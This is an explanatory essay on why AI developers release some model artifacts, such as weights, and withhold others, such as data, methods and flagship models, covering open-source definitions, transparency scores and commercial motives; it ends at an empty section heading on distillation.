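# Why AI developers release some parts of a model and withhold others, and the risks of depending on such releases

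## What can a developer release, and what does it usually keep back?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware and code can run the model without going through its developer. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, IBM and others publish such models. Most of them keep back the training data and training code, and some also keep back their strongest model. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026, but Kitson reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) that the company wants to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

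Partial openness means releasing some artifacts or rights while withholding others. An artifact is any separable product of building a model, such as its weights, code, training data or documentation. A developer can decide separately whether to release each one, and can attach conditions to whatever it releases. Two models that the press calls "open" may therefore let users do quite different things.

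### How a model is made, and what each stage leaves behind

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Training starts from weights that produce nonsense and adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of building and running such a model into six stages, which often overlap.

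Developers and hired data workers first collect examples from across the internet, clean them, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. During pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of these examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't designed for any particular task. Developers usually save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, during pre-training.

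Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning). They also reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning), using human judgements or automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. If so, a developer that publishes its pre-training methods but not its post-training methods is withholding a growing share of what makes the model good.

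The developer then builds a system around the model and runs it on servers. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content filters. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the model. Meta therefore gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training so that it would behave safely without the guardrails of Meta's own services, as Riley reported in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026). Once a system is running, its operator also collects records of how people use it and draws on them for later improvements.

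| Artifact | What its holder can do | What is out of reach without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Check it for private, copyrighted or biased material; remove or add sources and train again | Establishing what the model learned from |
| Data-processing code and documentation | Build a comparable dataset from other material | Knowing what the developer filtered out |
| Training code and settings | Repeat the training, on the same data or on other data | Reproducing the model |
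| Checkpoints | Study how abilities develop during training; resume from an earlier point | Seeing anything but the end result |
| Base weights | Apply a different post-training from the developer's | A clean start before the developer's choices about behaviour |
| Final weights | Run, fine-tune, compress, copy and inspect the finished model | Independence from someone else's servers |
| Post-training data and reward methods | Repeat or alter the refinement | Tracing a behaviour to the examples that taught it |
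| Inference code | Turn the weights into answers | Running the weights, unless somebody else writes such code |
| Filters, tools and standing instructions | Recreate the product around the model | Matching the hosted product's behaviour |
| Usage records | See what people do with the model; train a successor on it | Measuring the model's effects at first hand |

For everyday purposes, the final weights are the most useful item on the list. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of adapting a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical note-taking, and of running it on one's own machines so that sensitive data stays there. Users who have the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards. Running a large model takes a lot of hardware, though. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters (essentially, weights) and uses 42 billion of them for each token, which is a word or a piece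 of one. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the model running on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory, which leaves room for roughly ten bits per weight. Users can compress the weights further, usually with some loss of quality, but even at four bits each they would take up about 408 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory.

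Auditing a model's training data requires more than its weights. An outsider with the weights can question the model and examine its internal calculations, but the weights contain no list of the documents the model was trained on. If a model does very well on a published test whose questions were in its training data, the score may reflect memory more than ability. Only someone who can search the data can check whether the questions were there. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it examined adequately disclosed this overlap.

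Reproducing a model takes data, code and money. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most people could not repeat the work at full scale even with a complete set of artifacts. They also would not get the same weights if they tried. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the non-profit Open Source Initiative treats training as hard to replicate reliably, even for a system's own creators. With the data and code, a less wealthy user can still train a smaller version, or change one component and see what happens.

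### From closed to fully open

Bengio and colleagues rank release options on a seven-level scale. Outsiders cannot use models at the most closed level, such as Google's Flamingo. The next three levels are forms of hosted access, which means using a model on someone else's servers. Midjourney offers its image generator, Midjourney v7, only through a particular application. Anthropic lets customers' own software send requests to Claude 4 through a programming interface, or API. OpenAI goes a little further by letting customers fine-tune GPT-5, though the tuned model stays on OpenAI's servers.

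At the next level, developers release the weights, so users can download the model and run it on their own computers. The scale's examples of these open-weight models are Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, is one level more open. Its developers published weights, data and code, but under a licence that restricts some uses. The most open level is for fully open models, whose weights, training data and training code anyone may use, change and share. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one example.

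Publishing a model's weights gives up far more control than moving from one form of hosted access to another. With any form of hosted access, the developer can monitor users, change the model or switch it off. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall all the copies. A developer can therefore release the weights of a hosted model at any time, but after that it can restrict access only to later models.

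A single scale also combines two separate matters, which artifacts a developer publishes and what it allows people to do with them. BLOOM's users have the data, which users of most open-weight models lack, but some of those models come with fewer conditions, so neither they nor BLOOM are plainly more open. The scale also describes models, so one company can occupy several places on it at once. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and launched GPT-5 as a hosted service.

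### What counts as open source

Press reports often call any downloadable model "open source". The term is narrower for software, where it means that anyone may use, study, modify and share the program, and that its publisher supplies the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, spent two years on an equivalent for AI and published version 1.0 in October 2024. *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (InfoQ, 2024) reports that the new definition keeps the same four freedoms and requires that users have access to the components they need to exercise them.

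The Open Source Initiative decided that the preferred form for modifying an AI system has four parts: the software that turned raw data into a dataset, the software that trained the system, the resulting parameters, and all the training data that the developer can legally share. Weights alone provide only the third. Code must come under a licence that the Initiative has approved. Parameters must come under approved "terms", a looser word that the Initiative chose because it is still unclear whether anyone can hold copyright in weights.

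The phrase "legally share" carries a lot of the weight here. The Initiative sorts training data by what the law allows:

- Open data, which anyone may copy and pass on. The developer must share it.
- Public data, which others can inspect for as long as it stays online. The developer must give full details of where to find it.
- Obtainable data, which others can acquire, perhaps for a fee. The same duty applies.
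- Unshareable data, such as patients' records. The developer must describe what it is, how it came to be collected and what its characteristics are, so that a hospital, say, could assemble a dataset of identical structure from its own patients.

The description must be good enough that "a skilled person can recreate a substantially equivalent system" from the same or similar data, according to the August 2024 draft quoted in Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024).

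The treatment of training data was the most fiercely argued part of the definition. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports critics' view that a language model is open source only if its data is too, since withholding the data compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. The Initiative's answer is partly legal. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* lists privacy law, copyright, database rights and trade secrets among the obstacles to distributing large datasets across borders. An article from All Things Open, an open-source publication, notes that exceptions in European Union copyright law let developers train on some copyrighted works but not redistribute them. Requiring open-source developers to publish all their training data would therefore confine them to smaller datasets, while their proprietary competitors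 could keep training on the rest.

The Initiative also denies that training data is the equivalent of source code. It argues that people who modify a trained model do not always go back to its data, and that the volunteer groups who analysed existing systems during the drafting rated the training and data-processing code as more important than the data for modifying a model. It adds that the software definition did not require full reproducibility either, but only made it possible.

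The Initiative's argument holds for someone adapting a model to legal drafting, who needs only the weights and code. It is much weaker for someone who wants to find out whether a model has absorbed private correspondence, or to retrain it without one newspaper's articles, because a description of the data, however detailed, is not enough for either task. In practice, the developer also explains why its own data cannot be shared, and the Initiative reviews legal documents, not individual AI systems, so the arrangement depends heavily on the developer's candour.

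Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, said in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say* that the Initiative should have helped to define a spectrum of openness instead of a "one size fits all" standard. By contrast, Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) saw the definition's main value in its clear stance on what does not count as open source, though it considered the questions about data sharing still contentious.

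Before the Initiative released its definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. OLMo passed, as did Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, Google's T5, and Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both.

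### Openwashing, and three releases compared

Critics accuse a company of "openwashing" when it advertises a model as open source but withholds parts that the term implies it has released. Governments are considering whether to exempt open-weight models from some regulatory requirements, and loose use of the label can make it harder to tell which models deserve an exemption.

Descriptions of Muse Spark Open show how loosely the term "open source" is used. Meta's announcement accurately calls the model "open-weight" and says that its licence has "limited commercial terms". But in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post on the website of a widely used software library for building neural networks, Meta's PyTorch team called the same model "a top open source choice for safety" and added that "Meta loves open source". That label is wrong by the Initiative's definition. It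 is harder to tell whether this is openwashing or habit, because the post's headline uses the right term and people with less to gain use "open source" just as loosely. For example, Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts models for download, described an earlier release, Muse Glimmer, as coming from "the OGs of open source LLMs".

Muse Glimmer makes a useful comparison, because the same developer published it two months earlier on quite different terms.

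| | Muse Spark Open (Meta, October 2026) | Muse Glimmer (Meta, August 2026) | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, 816 billion parameters | Yes, 30 billion parameters | Yes |
| Training data | No release known | No release known | Yes |
| Training code | For fine-tuning | No release known | Yes |
| Terms | Muse Model License: free for many developers, with some uses barred and a separate agreement for large hosting providers | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence | Free use, change and sharing |
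| Can outsiders run and fine-tune it? | Yes, within the licence | Yes | Yes |
| Can outsiders audit the data? | No | No | Yes |
| Can outsiders repeat the training with other data? | No | No | Yes, given enough computing power |
| Open source by the 2024 definition? | No | The licence qualifies; weights alone do not | Passed the Initiative's trial |

Muse Glimmer's permissive licence does not make the model any easier to reproduce. Meta distilled it from the much larger Muse, meaning that it trained Muse Glimmer on Muse's outputs to give it similar abilities. In August 2026 Muse was still proprietary, so anyone hoping to repeat the process would have needed an unreleased model as well as Meta's data and methods. This hardly matters to a company that only wants to build a product on the model, and Muse Glimmer is the freer of the two. But Muse Glimmer is no more help than Muse to a researcher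 who wants to know where the model's answers come from.

### Openness and transparency

Letting people download a model is separate from disclosing information about it, and a developer can do either without the other. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023, measures what companies disclose. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, one of which is whether the company publishes the model's weights. Thirty-four indicators concern the ingredients of a model, such as data, computing power and training code; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use and effects.

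The average score was just under 41. The published group averages imply a mean of about 50 for the five companies with an open-weight flagship and about 35 for the eight closed developers. But IBM and the Israeli firm AI21 Labs raised the open-weight average. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the history of the index, and AI21 Labs scored 66. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30, which is below the average for the closed developers. Among the closed developers, Writer, which sells AI to businesses and offered its flagship only through an API, scored above 70.

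| Companies | Flagship's release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, AI21 Labs | Open weights | 81 on average |
| DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | Open weights | 30 on average |
| xAI, Midjourney | Hosted access only | 14 each |

These numbers warrant some caution. The index judges each company by one flagship model, so Mistral, assessed on Mistral Medium 3, counts as closed even though it has published the weights of other models. Seven companies wrote their own reports; for the other six, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, the researchers relied on public documents. The companies that took part scored considerably higher. The drop from an average of 58 in 2024 may also be less serious than it looks, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Still, some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not a year later.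 Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from most transparent in the first to least transparent in the third.

A company's transparency seems to depend more on who its customers are than on whether it publishes weights. IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found such firms consistently more transparent than those that sell to consumers or to both. With only 13 companies to compare, the link is tentative but plausible, since a bank or an insurer may well want to know what went into a model before signing a contract.

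The companies disclosed least about the ingredients of their models. The median company earned 6 of the 34 points available in this category, Mistral and Midjourney earned none, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most three. Nine of the 13 companies disclosed whose computers they had trained on, the only fact in the category that a large majority disclosed.

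## Why would a company give away a model that was expensive to train?

A company that publishes a model's weights gives competitors something that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make, and most of the people who use it pay the company nothing. Companies usually expect the release to earn or save them money elsewhere. Some also say they are acting for the public good, and a few developers have nothing to sell.

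### Making a complement cheap

A complement is a product that is worth more when another product is cheap or plentiful. Cheap flights bring hotels more guests, so a hotel owner on a remote island might gain from running an airline at a loss. AI models and the computing that runs them are also complements.

Suppose a company rents out computing and earns nothing from models. It charges customers $4 for each job they run and keeps $2 after its costs. Each job also needs a model, and the only good one belongs to another firm, which charges $6 a job. At a total of $10 a job, customers run 100 million jobs a year and the computing company makes $200 million. It then spends $150 million training an equally good model and lets anyone download it, so customers no longer have to pay the $6 fee. If they respond by running 300 million jobs the next year, the company makes $600 million from computing,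 or $450 million after paying for the model.

These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them:

| What happens | Jobs on the company's computers | Margin at $2 a job | Cost of training | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company releases nothing | 100 million | $200m | $0 | $200m |
| It releases a model and use triples | 300 million | $600m | $150m | $450m |
| It releases a model and use grows by half | 150 million | $300m | $150m | $150m |
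| It releases a model and use triples, but rivals supply half of the extra computing | 200 million | $400m | $150m | $250m |
| Another firm releases a model and use triples | 300 million | $600m | $0 | $600m |

The release pays for itself only if it brings at least 75 million extra jobs to the company's own computers. The company does best when another firm pays to train the free model, so it has good reason to praise other developers' releases. It needs to train its own only if it doubts that others will keep releasing good models, or that those models will run on its computers.

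Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, is the clearest real example. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president who helps lead its Nemotron models, said in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro* that releasing them is "actually a business decision" rather than charity. He said Nvidia has to train models to learn what its future chips should be good at, because customers such as Meta guard what they know. Nvidia could do that without releasing the models, but it publishes them because whenever AI grows, it has a chance to sell more systems. It also publishes training data and methods, which Catanzaro said it can do because its business depends on systems and not on the model.

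Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to *Open-Source Speed Demon*. Chinese companies could undermine the plan, the article says. They have lately built the most capable open-weight models and are developing alternatives to Nvidia's chips and software, and DeepSeek has reportedly trained a forthcoming model entirely on Huawei's chips. If free models run well on other companies' chips, some of the extra demand these models create will go to those companies instead of Nvidia.

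Investors have not always accepted that cheap models are good for chip sales. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, along with reports of very low training costs. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent between 24 and 27 January because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Nvidia's quarterly revenue then rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga attributes this to people using models far more as they became cheaper. But closed developers were also buying chips as fast as they could that year, so the figures are better evidence that R1 did not cause demand for chips to collapse than that open models raised it.

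Alibaba sells cloud computing. In *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI*, its chairman argued that companies that only make models struggle to earn money from open ones, whereas Alibaba can publish its Qwen models and charge people who train and develop on its servers. A year earlier, he had predicted that AI applications would spread through open source and expressed confidence in Alibaba's largest three-year investment in computing infrastructure to date (Alibaba, 2025). Open models are tied less closely to Alibaba's sales than to Nvidia's, because Qwen runs just as well in a competitor's cloud.

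Share prices offer some support for Tsai's distinction. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, shares in its rivals Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which depend mainly on their models, fell 35 and 17 percent over the three days Taboga examined, while Alibaba's fell less than 1 percent. Taboga does not attribute these falls to the launch alone, because over the same days companies reported earnings, chip shares fell more widely, and fighting resumed between the United States and Iran.

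Meta's complement is its apps. The company made $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land, and it uses models in the services that carry the ads. If good models are cheap everywhere, no supplier can charge Meta much for one. Meta also had no cloud business of its own when it was building up Llama, its earlier family of open-weight models. Analysts cited by the Columbia Journalism Review thought openness therefore suited it, because Google's and Amazon's clouds could host Llama. Still, someone who downloads a Meta model may never open Facebook, so Meta gains mostly through lower costs and very little through extra sales. By July 2026 it was also selling access to a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, at a price that Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) called aggressive, which means that any weights Meta gives away compete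 with its own paid product.

### Lowering the prices that rivals can charge

Once weights are public, any hosting provider can offer the model. Providers then undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of running it, and a closed developer has to offer a model that is noticeably better, or cheaper, to keep its customers. Lower prices help a company that buys AI or sells a complement to it. Closed developers also pay for their next models partly out of the profit on current ones, as Lü (2026) points out in *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Lower prices can therefore weaken a competitor for years.

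DeepSeek's behavior fits this description. It charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output when OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1-preview, a model with similar strengths. But DeepSeek may not have set out to hurt OpenAI, since a low price also attracts users.

The most suggestive evidence that open releases have lowered the prices of closed models came on 30 July 2026, three weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in three versions. OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest, by about 80 percent and that of Terra, the middle one, by 20 percent, but didn't change the price of Sol, the strongest. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentioned growing pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Those models compete hardest at the bottom of the range, where OpenAI cut prices most.

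OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives another reason for the price cut: the models had become cheaper to run. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the company as saying that improvements to its low-level software had reduced serving costs by 20 percent. There may have been other savings, but 20 percent is far less than the 80 percent price cut, so OpenAI probably gave up some of its margin on Luna. It may have been responding to another closed developer, though, since the new price put Luna just below Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Lü cites a price index from the research firm Silicon Data in which closed models became cheaper during 2026, and attributes the fall mainly to a price war between OpenAI and Google. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) instead describes American companies releasing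 cheaper models to keep customers who were leaving for Chinese ones.

Open developers' own prices do not always fall either. Two weeks after OpenAI's cut, DeepSeek announced that it would raise the peak price of its V4 Pro model's output from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens.

Longer price series don't settle the cause either. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and found that the trend changed most sharply in May 2024. DeepSeek had just entered the market with V2 at 14 cents per million input tokens, which supports the idea that open models drove prices down. But in the same month OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which offered the abilities of the $30 GPT-4 for $5. Du's test can't show which release caused the change. Prices of the most expensive models did not fall steadily.

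Large price gaps between open and closed models have also persisted. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models were 90 percent cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence. A gap that large could not last if customers regarded the two as interchangeable. *State of AI* (2026) studied traffic through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. It found that demand responds only weakly to price and that closed developers can still charge more for work their customers consider critical.

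Customers do eventually switch. By Taboga's estimate, closed models from the four leading American developers handled 62 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in one week of January 2026 and 23 percent in one week of July. The amount of text they processed still nearly tripled. Switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so other customers have probably moved more slowly. Open models probably helped push down the price of cheap closed models in 2026, but there is much less reason to think they did the same to flagships. None of these studies compares closed models' prices before and after open releases while accounting for falling costs and competition among closed developers.

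### What bond markets make of open releases

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines whether investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. It builds on an earlier finding by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that yields on long-term American government bonds fell around the releases of AI models, most of them closed. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price, and it tends to rise when investors expect faster growth, more borrowing or higher inflation.

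Björkegren added open-weight models, for a total of 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. He followed yields from 15 business days before each release to 15 after it. Because many of these windows overlapped, he used a regression that estimates a separate effect for each day around an open release and each day around a closed one, relative to the general trend.

Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. The two movements roughly cancelled out when all 47 releases were pooled. The gap between open and closed releases is the best supported result, since a gap that large would appear less than 1 percent of the time if there were no real difference. The rise around open releases is less certain, and in several checks it was hard to distinguish from the ordinary trend. Open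 models also tend to be weaker and are more often Chinese, so Björkegren split the releases by performance, by distance from the best model at the time and, among the open ones, by country. None of these factors consistently explained the pattern.

One of his possible explanations is close to the complement argument. A model that any company can adapt may lead many companies to invest in computers and staff, and some of them will borrow to do it. Investors might instead expect open models to bring faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe, or the release dates may have coincided with other news. The study doesn't measure borrowing or what rivals charge. Its results for shares are too imprecise to settle much, but if anything they count against the complement argument, because Nvidia's shares did worse around open releases than around closed ones in 2023 and 2024.

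### Users, unpaid improvements and a name

Outsiders who build on a model can make it more useful at no cost to its developer. In October 2024, for instance, Nvidia published its own refined version of Meta's Llama 3.1, along with a human preference dataset it had used. Meta was free to learn from both. Meta benefits from such work mainly by learning what to do in the next version, because outsiders can't edit Llama's original weights the way volunteers can improve an ordinary open-source program.

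Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to estimate how much this is worth by fitting an economic model to Hugging Face data on AI models and their adoption. In the economic model, owners choose how open to be, and application developers then choose what to build on. They estimated that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the remainder to later gains, as the owner learns from what outsiders do, makes a better successor and attracts more outsiders.

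However, their method assumes that owners chose a profitable level of openness, so when short-term income does not cover the costs, it counts the shortfall as long-term value. The estimate shows how large later gains would have to be for openness to make commercial sense, but the data would look the same if an owner had published its models out of conviction.

A little-known company may also publish weights to become better known. Anyone can test a downloadable model, which helps a developer whose claims people have no particular reason to believe. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 as an open model, and it came third on a widely followed index of AI performance. Within days, the company was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at about $30 billion, roughly a hundred times its annual recurring revenue in June. Openness can't fully explain this success, because Moonshot had only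 promised the weights at that stage, and early customers were responding to test scores and a hosted service.

Companies cite recruiting as a motive, but outsiders can rarely check this. Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that researchers want to work on open systems that many people will use, and that this helped Meta hire the best of them. Catanzaro's career suggests how this might work. He told Interconnects that he was a graduate student at Berkeley in 2006 when Nvidia's chief scientist visited and encouraged people to try CUDA, the company's new programming system. Part of his code ran about 200 times faster, and he traces his involvement with Nvidia to that visit. This is one man's story about a programming tool rather than a model. Resignations after a company stopped publishing its work would be better evidence.

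### Customers a developer cannot serve itself

Demand for Kimi K3 was so high that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and temporarily stopped taking new subscribers. A developer that releases its model can let hosting providers serve customers it would otherwise have to turn away. K3's licence requires large providers to negotiate a commercial agreement with Moonshot, so Moonshot may earn something from customers it can't serve itself.

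Other customers won't send their data to the developer. Banks, hospitals and public bodies often have to document where their information goes, and Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence. A European hospital that would never use Moonshot's service could run K3 on servers it controls. It is unclear how many such customers exist. Taboga points out that downloaded weights come with no contract, no support and nobody to hold liable, and that running them takes specialist staff. For most buyers, then, the weights are useful only if another company turns them into a service.

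### Political standing

In the summer of 2026 the American government was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, and companies feared it would restrict open weights. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, argued that open-weight models widen access, keep suppliers competing and let more people look for flaws. It conceded that nobody can recall weights after release. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the list later grew to 235 companies, including Amazon and OpenAI.

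A company that publishes models can present itself as serving the national interest, and the universities and small firms that depend on its models may speak up for it. Openness can also exempt a company from some regulation in the European Union. But a company gives up much less by signing a letter than by releasing a model, and OpenAI could sign while keeping its flagship model closed.

Companies on both sides take positions that suit their businesses, though this does not make their arguments wrong. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips, and identified Anthropic as the clearest public sceptic. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they improve, because nobody can revoke or update them.

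### Zuckerberg's reasons in 2024 and 2026

Mark Zuckerberg has twice explained Meta's policy at length. He published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, when Meta was releasing its strongest Llama model, and *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026, on the day Meta released the much smaller Muse Glimmer.

| Subject | July 2024 | August 2026 | Whose interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on rivals | Meta must not rely on a competitor's closed platform, as it had relied on Apple's | Not raised | Meta's |
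| Income | Meta does not sell access to models, so free weights cost it little | Not raised | Meta's |
| Outside help | Shared tools and standards make Meta's systems better and cheaper | Not raised | Meta's and developers' |
| Value of a lead | Competition is so close that one release gives little away | Even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" | Meta's and, in 2026, the country's |
| Power | Openness stops a few companies from holding it all | A balance of power that favours individuals is what keeps people safe | The public's |
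| Security | Many people can inspect and repair open systems | The same, with defenders using capable models too | The public's |
| American leadership | An open ecosystem helps the United States and its allies | The same, with looser rules on training data and protection for distillation | Both |

Zuckerberg was franker about money in the 2024 letter. He set out what Meta stood to gain, then argued that the world would gain as well. The 2026 letter gives almost no commercial reasons, and PPC Land noticed that the word "advertising" does not appear in its more than 6,500 words. Zuckerberg may have come to care more about the public argument. The old reasons may also have stopped applying, since Meta had begun to sell access to its models and he now treats a short lead as worth protecting. He had already become more cautious by July 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported on another essay, in which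 he wrote about the risks of superintelligence and the need for care over what to open-source.

Sharing AI widely also has a different meaning in each letter. In 2024 it meant releasing weights that other people could keep. The later letter is mostly about personal agents that Meta will run for billions of people, free or for a fee, and its promise on openness is to resume releasing "some open source models soon". Hosted agents let people use a powerful model, but Meta keeps control of it. If concentrated power is the danger, publishing weights is the stronger remedy, and the later letter commits Meta to rather little of that.

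Zuckerberg's requests to government would also help Meta. He wants fewer restrictions on training data and a right to distil other models, which means training on their outputs. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) noted that the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models. But Zuckerberg also opposes restrictions on foreign open models, several of which compete directly with Meta's. This is some evidence that he is acting on principle, though a company that wants cheap models everywhere would also oppose those restrictions.

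### How to tell principle from profit

Some developers release models for non-commercial reasons. The Allen Institute for AI and the BigScience collaboration had no chips or advertisements to sell when they published OLMo and BLOOM. They followed the scientific norm that other people should be able to check a result and build on it. Company employees can hold the same belief. Catanzaro says he argued for openness inside Nvidia for some time before the company agreed.

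The motives of companies that stay closed also deserve suspicion. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it promised to encourage its researchers to publish, and it released its first language model openly. It later withheld weights, citing the risk of misuse. According to Björkegren, some observers responded that the secrecy began around the time the models became commercially valuable.

A developer's behaviour when its beliefs and commercial interests conflict is better evidence of its motive than its statements, because a company with a commercial reason to publish can also sincerely believe in publishing. A developer that wants to spread power should keep releasing its best models even after it takes the lead or starts selling access to them, while one that wants to make a complement cheaper should stop once free weights cost it more than they bring in. Meta's decision to publish Muse Spark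 Open and keep the stronger Muse Wonder looks more like the second, although a company worried about misuse might do the same.

It is harder than it seems to infer a company's motives from what it releases. Scientific norms call for sharing data, code and methods as well as weights, so releasing weights alone is poor evidence that a company is motivated by those norms. But Nvidia publishes data and methods too, for reasons that its own vice president calls self-interested. A better test of Nvidia's motives would be whether it made its models run equally well on competitors' chips.

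A developer could also bind itself in advance, for example by promising to publish each flagship model within a fixed time and giving an outside body the power to enforce the promise. This would be a serious constraint only for a company that was waiting to see whether openness still benefited it, since one that intended to publish anyway would give up nothing. In the 2026 letter, Zuckerberg gives Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, but gives nobody the power to require Meta to release one.

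## Why keep back the training data, the methods or the strongest model?

Developers withhold different parts of a model for different reasons. Copyright law, for example, can explain why a company doesn't publish its training data, but not why it sells its strongest model only through an API.

### Training data

Publishing a dataset means handing out a copy of every work in it, which copyright law may forbid even where it allows training. Publication would also make the developer easier to sue. An author who suspects that a model learned from her books usually has to file a lawsuit before she can see the developer's records, but she could search a public dataset herself. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

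Text from the web also contains a lot of personal information, some of which people posted about somebody else. If a person asks a developer to delete a page about them, the developer can remove it from its own dataset before the next training run, but it can't remove the page from thousands of downloaded copies. Records of conversations with users are even more sensitive, and a customer who lets a company learn from them hasn't agreed to let strangers read them.

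Good data is costly too. Developers pay publishers for licences, and they pay programmers, doctors and lawyers to write and grade examples. DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out the true cost of its data, according to a September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. A rival that could download a finished dataset would avoid most of this expense. The data would also stay useful for longer than weights would, because the rival could clean, extend and reuse it to train many models of its own.

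These reasons are much weaker for withholding a list of sources. A list doesn't contain anyone's articles or medical history, and a rival would still have to collect the material. It would mainly help people deciding whether to sue and competitors looking for sources. A company that won't publish even a list is therefore probably protecting itself more than the people in its data.

### Methods

A training recipe specifies which data to use and in what proportions, what to reward, and the order of the steps. Developers find good recipes largely by trial and error, so most of what they spend goes on attempts that nobody outside the company sees. Suppose a developer has 20 ideas for improving its post-training, only one of them works, and each costs $2 million to test. A rival that tested the same ideas in random order would spend $21 million on average to find the one that works. If the developer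 published its method, the rival would spend only $2 million.

Some companies publish their methods anyway. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model quickly across many chips (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). Moonshot can benefit from sharing this software because it makes K3 cheaper to run and therefore more attractive to hosting providers, and the large ones need a commercial agreement with Moonshot.

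Moonshot gave less detail when it announced the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, described the announcement as a launch post rather than a technical report, and said the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, the new post-training recipe was the most valuable thing Moonshot could withhold.

### Reasoning traces and the distillation disputes

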